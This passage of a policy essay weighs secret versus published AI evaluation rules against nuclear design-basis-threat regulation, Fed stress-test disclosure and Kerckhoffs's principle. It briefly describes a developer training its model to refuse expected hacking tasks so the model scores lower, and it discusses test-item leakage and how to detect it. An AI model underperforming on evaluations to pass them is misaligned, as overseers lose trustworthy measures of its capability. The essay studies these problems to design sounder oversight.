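Stelling and colleagues found few such checks. They scored the published policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria, which they adapted from older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors. The median overall score was 18 per cent, and the best, Anthropic's, was 34. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54. (The scores cover written promises in 2025. A company may do more than it promises, and may have changed its policy since.)

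The thresholds were often vague. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many relied on words such as "severe". OpenAI's definition of Critical is also vague, since experts could reasonably disagree about whether fifteen systems are "many". Some policies also measure risk against what competitors do. OpenAI's 2025 version, for instance, lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. If every company had such a clause, one careless release could lead them all to loosen their requirements.

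Some companies had also weakened their commitments without a clear justification. Stelling and colleagues argue that without a list of changes and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat. But publication at least lets them compare the old and new texts. It also gives regulators a text to enforce. California requires large developers to publish these policies and can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own policy, though it is not yet clear what counts as a violation.

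The comparison with the NSA's benchmark is imperfect because these companies set the threshold, run the test and sell the model. The NSA has no model to sell, so it has less reason to be lenient. But it can also change a classified threshold without outsiders being able to compare the new version with the old one.

### The attacker a nuclear plant must withstand

American nuclear plants must defend themselves against a "design basis threat", a description of the attackers they should expect. The short public version, in eCFR's *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*, describes attackers who are well trained, willing to die and armed with automatic weapons. They may come in several groups through several entrances, with help from an employee who disables the alarms. The plant must also be ready for a bomb in a land vehicle or a boat, and for a cyber attack.

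The regulation does not give the number of attackers or the size of the bombs. Plants get such details in restricted guidance, much of it Safeguards Information, a legal category for sensitive but unclassified details of nuclear security. Readers must pass a background check and have a need to know, but they don't need a full clearance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *10 CFR 73, Physical Protection of Plants and Materials* lists one such guide, on plans for responding to an attack, that the public can't get because it is Safeguards Information. Anyone who acquires this information must protect it, whether or not they run a plant. Congress could use this category as a model if it passed a law to protect AI test items.

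It makes sense to hide the numbers because attackers who learned that a nuclear plant had to be able to stop six people (an invented figure) could bring twelve. An AI threshold such as 120 tasks out of 200 is less sensitive, because it measures the attacker's tool and, at most indirectly, the strength of anyone's defences. The NRC also tells the plants what they have to prepare for, but an evaluator who gave an AI developer the test items could spoil the test.

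The design basis threat has been in the regulations since 1979, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule*. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC strengthened it through orders to existing plants, dated 29 April 2003. It proposed a public rule with similar requirements in November 2005 (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2005) and issued the final version in March 2007. The public could comment on the proposal only after the plants had been under the orders for more than two years.

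Officials could reasonably start with private instructions for AI, similarly, and publish the general rules later. A deadline for publication would help, since several generations of AI models come out in four years.

The final rule, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), also answered a petition from the Committee to Bridge the Gap, a nuclear watchdog group, which wanted plants to prepare for an attack on the scale of 11 September, including one from the air. The public list omits aircraft. Public Citizen, the consumer group that later joined the call to release the White House framework, challenged the omission in court with others. In *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit rejected the challenge and accepted the NRC's explanation that defending against aircraft was mainly a job for other parts of the government, such as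 the armed forces, and that plants already had to prepare to limit the damage.

Public Citizen lost, but it could make its argument because anyone could see that the public rule left out aircraft. Outsiders know only through leaks what the White House framework leaves out.

The NRC's rule also weakens the argument that a published framework would show adversaries where the gaps are. The regulation leaves out aircraft and exempts some operators that store spent fuel from preparing for a bomb in a boat. The NRC published that exemption even though it might interest an attacker, and operators need to know which duties apply to them.

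Inspectors check the restricted part by staging mock attacks at each plant at least once every three years. A trained team with laser-equipped guns tries to reach equipment whose destruction could damage the reactor core, while the plant's guards try to stop them. The guards know an exercise is coming and what sort of enemy to expect, but not the plan of attack. The NRC sends Congress a classified report and a public report on the results every year.

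The inspections had a conflict of interest early on. In 2004 the nuclear industry chose the security company Wackenhut to supply the mock attackers, but Wackenhut also guarded about half of the plants, so its attackers would sometimes be testing their own colleagues.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2006 that NRC staff had removed some weapons from a draft of the threat after hearing from the industry. It warned that this made the threat appear to be based on what companies found reasonable to defend against. The public could not judge whether the removals were sensible because it could not see which weapons were involved. AI companies that comment privately on a secret framework create the same suspicion, even if their comments are good.

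The comparison with AI fails in two further ways. A nuclear plant needs an NRC licence, so it has to accept the agency's inspectors, whereas an AI developer can decline the government's review. Guns and trucks improve slowly, so the NRC can use roughly the same description of an attacker for years, but hacking tasks may become too easy for new models within months. A threshold described in words would stay useful much longer than the tasks, which is another reason to publish the description and keep the tasks separate.

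### How the Federal Reserve tests banks

Every year the Federal Reserve estimates how much each large bank would lose in a hypothetical severe recession, which helps determine how much capital (shareholders' money that can absorb losses) the bank must hold. Suppose a bank's capital equals 12 per cent of its assets, with riskier assets counting for more. The Fed's models project that the recession would reduce this to 9 per cent, and the bank plans to pay dividends worth 0.5 per cent of its weighted assets over the next year. The bank must then hold a buffer of 3 + 0.5 = 3.5 per cent on top of its basic requirement. If its weighted assets are $500 billion, the buffer is $17.5 billion. With a smaller projected loss, the bank could lend more or pay its shareholders more.

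The Fed gives banks the details of the stress test's recession by 15 February and publishes each bank's results in June. Since 2019 it has also described its models and listed the most important variables in each. According to the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), there are 21 component models. The Fed withheld their full equations and coefficients, the numbers that convert a given rise in unemployment into a loss on credit cards, for example. It also validated the models internally.

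Michael Barr, a Fed governor, defended this balance in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025), comparing full disclosure to handing out the questions before an exam. But the recession scenario is more like the exam question, and the Fed already released that in February, before it ran the test. This did little harm because the main part of the test used the loans and other assets that banks held on the previous 31 December, which they could no longer change.

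The equations were more sensitive because the Fed did not write new ones each year. A bank that knew them could rearrange its lending before the next test. Suppose the Fed's models project a 4 per cent loss on two kinds of loan, but the bank's own analysts expect 4 per cent on the first and 8 per cent on the second. If the bank moves $10 billion from the first to the second, the projected loss on that money stays at $400 million, while the loss its analysts expect in a real recession doubles to $800 million. The bank can probably also charge a higher interest rate on the riskier loans.

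Banks gamed the test even without the equations. Barr says that in the late 2010s some bought short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the ones in the tests. The contracts were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and they cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. But the contracts offered little real protection, because renewing them would have become extremely expensive as a recession began. Supervisors eventually dealt with the practice.

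Barr takes this as a warning of what banks would do with more information. But hiding the equations did not stop them, because they only needed to know that the test would involve a deep recession. Likewise, an AI developer that hasn't seen the test could lower its model's score by training the model to refuse the kinds of hacking tasks the developer expects.

Banks complained that they could not tell why their capital requirements changed from year to year. On 24 December 2024 the Bank Policy Institute, the American Bankers Association, the US Chamber of Commerce and two Ohio trade groups sued the Fed over its stress tests in a federal court in Ohio. Bloomberg Government's *Banks Sue Fed in Challenge to How Stress Tests Are Conducted* (2024) reports that they wanted the public to be able to comment on the tests' design, but did not ask the court to abolish the tests. According to Banking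 Dive, they argued that the Fed's models were "adopted in secret" and produced "vacillating and unexplained" requirements.

The Fed had announced the day before the lawsuit that it would propose publishing the models. In May 2025 a judge paused the case at both sides' request to give the Fed time to make the proposal. The plaintiffs had already asked for judgment under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make rules, but the pause left open whether the secrecy had been lawful.

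In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish everything about the models, including their equations, coefficients, limitations and the alternatives it had considered. It would also seek comments each year on the hypothetical recession and on any material change to the models. A change would count as material if it could move any bank's projected capital ratio by at least 0.2 percentage points, or the ratios of all the banks by an average of 0.1. To leave time for comments, the Fed would release the recession scenario in mid-October and test the assets that banks held on 30 September, so the date for measuring assets would still precede the release.

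In their staff memo in *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability*, Aiken, Williams and colleagues (2025) expected publication to make the test fairer, help banks plan and let academics suggest improvements. They also conceded that banks might all come to rely on the Fed's models, and that consultation might delay important changes while risks built up.

Barr voted against the proposal. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025), he predicted that banks would object to anything that raised their requirements but not to anything that understated their risks, so each round of comments would weaken the test. He also calculated that the new models for credit, market and operational risk would have made projected capital about $115 billion higher in the 2024 or 2025 test. The Fed expected a revised model of banks' revenues to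 offset most of this, but Barr doubted that the offset would last. He also criticized the Fed for admitting that gaming would increase without estimating by how much. This seems a serious gap, since the case for the proposal depends on its benefits being larger than the harm from gaming.

His best point may have been that the Fed could not make the models secret again once it had published them. It could only replace them, even though most of a good model is worth keeping.

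In February 2026 the Fed froze the banks' existing buffers until 2027 while it overhauled the test. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, objected that the stagnation he had predicted was already happening. A one-year freeze is weak evidence of stagnation, because it resulted from the overhaul and may not happen again.

The Fed adopted the final rules in September 2026 by six votes to one, with Barr dissenting again (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). According to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*, the rules are much like the proposals. Banks with large trading businesses will face two imagined market crashes each year, and the Fed will count whichever causes the larger loss. That should make it harder for a bank to tailor its trades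 to one crash. From 2028 the Fed will also average each bank's results over two years. It expects the changes together to halve the typical year-to-year movement in requirements.

It is too early to say whether banks will exploit the published equations. The NSA should not take the Fed's decision as a reason to publish hacking tasks, because those could help someone break into a hospital, unlike data on a bank's loans. Public consultation would also be too slow for the tasks. The Fed took eleven months to go from proposal to final rules, and some AI tests become too easy in less time. Officials could consult the public about which agencies receive a model and how appeals work, since these need not change as quickly.

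The banks also had a legal argument that AI developers may lack, because the Fed's test sets a binding requirement. Barr wanted to remove that argument by using the test only to inform supervisors and setting capital requirements through ordinary regulation. The Fed could then have kept its models private and changed them quickly. The NSA's test falls between a binding test and a purely informative one, because it is part of a voluntary scheme but its result can affect when customers get a model. The more the government relies on that result to control a release, the stronger the developer's case for being told how officials reach it.

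### Is a test item like a key?

In 1883 the Dutch-born linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Cryptographers still follow this rule, known as Kerckhoffs's principle. The enemy will sooner or later capture a cipher machine or bribe a clerk. An army can change a key in minutes, but it may need years to design and distribute a new cipher.

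In an AI review, the rules would correspond to the cipher and the test items to the key. A well-designed review should still work if a foreign state has read the rules, and officials should probably assume that one has, given how quickly reporters got an outline of the August framework. This principle doesn't require anyone to publish the rules, and the NSA has long classified some of its ciphers. But if a review would fail because an adversary knew its deadlines, the deadlines need to be fixed even if they are secret.

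Test items also differ from cryptographic keys in what they cost and what they reveal. A computer can generate a new key for almost nothing, while each multiple-choice question in the WMDP benchmark cost at least $48. A key is a random number that reveals nothing about the world, but a hacking task might reveal an unrepaired flaw in a real mail server. Replacing the task would protect the test, but the server would still be vulnerable.

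Evaluators also have to show a task to the model each time they use it, which risks exposing the task, like typing a password into somebody else's computer. Replacing stolen tasks repairs less of the damage than replacing a stolen key, because a model trained on stolen hacking tasks may get better at other hacking tasks too, whereas a stolen key does not help a thief guess the next one.

However, leaking a few test tasks does less harm than leaking an encryption key. A stolen key can expose every message encrypted with it, whereas a model that has memorised a few of 200 tasks will score only slightly too high.

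The Fed's hypothetical recession worked more like a cryptographic key than its equations did, because the Fed wrote a new one every year and released it after the date used to measure the banks' assets. AI evaluators could similarly take a sealed copy of the finished model before writing some of the tasks, so that the developer could not have trained that copy on them.

New tasks would also help evaluators find out whether the old ones had leaked. Suppose a model solves 65 of 100 old tasks and 45 of 100 new ones. If the two sets were equally hard and nothing had leaked, chance would produce a gap that large less than 1 per cent of the time. The evaluators would still have to show that the new tasks were not harder, perhaps by giving both sets to an older model whose training ended before either set existed.
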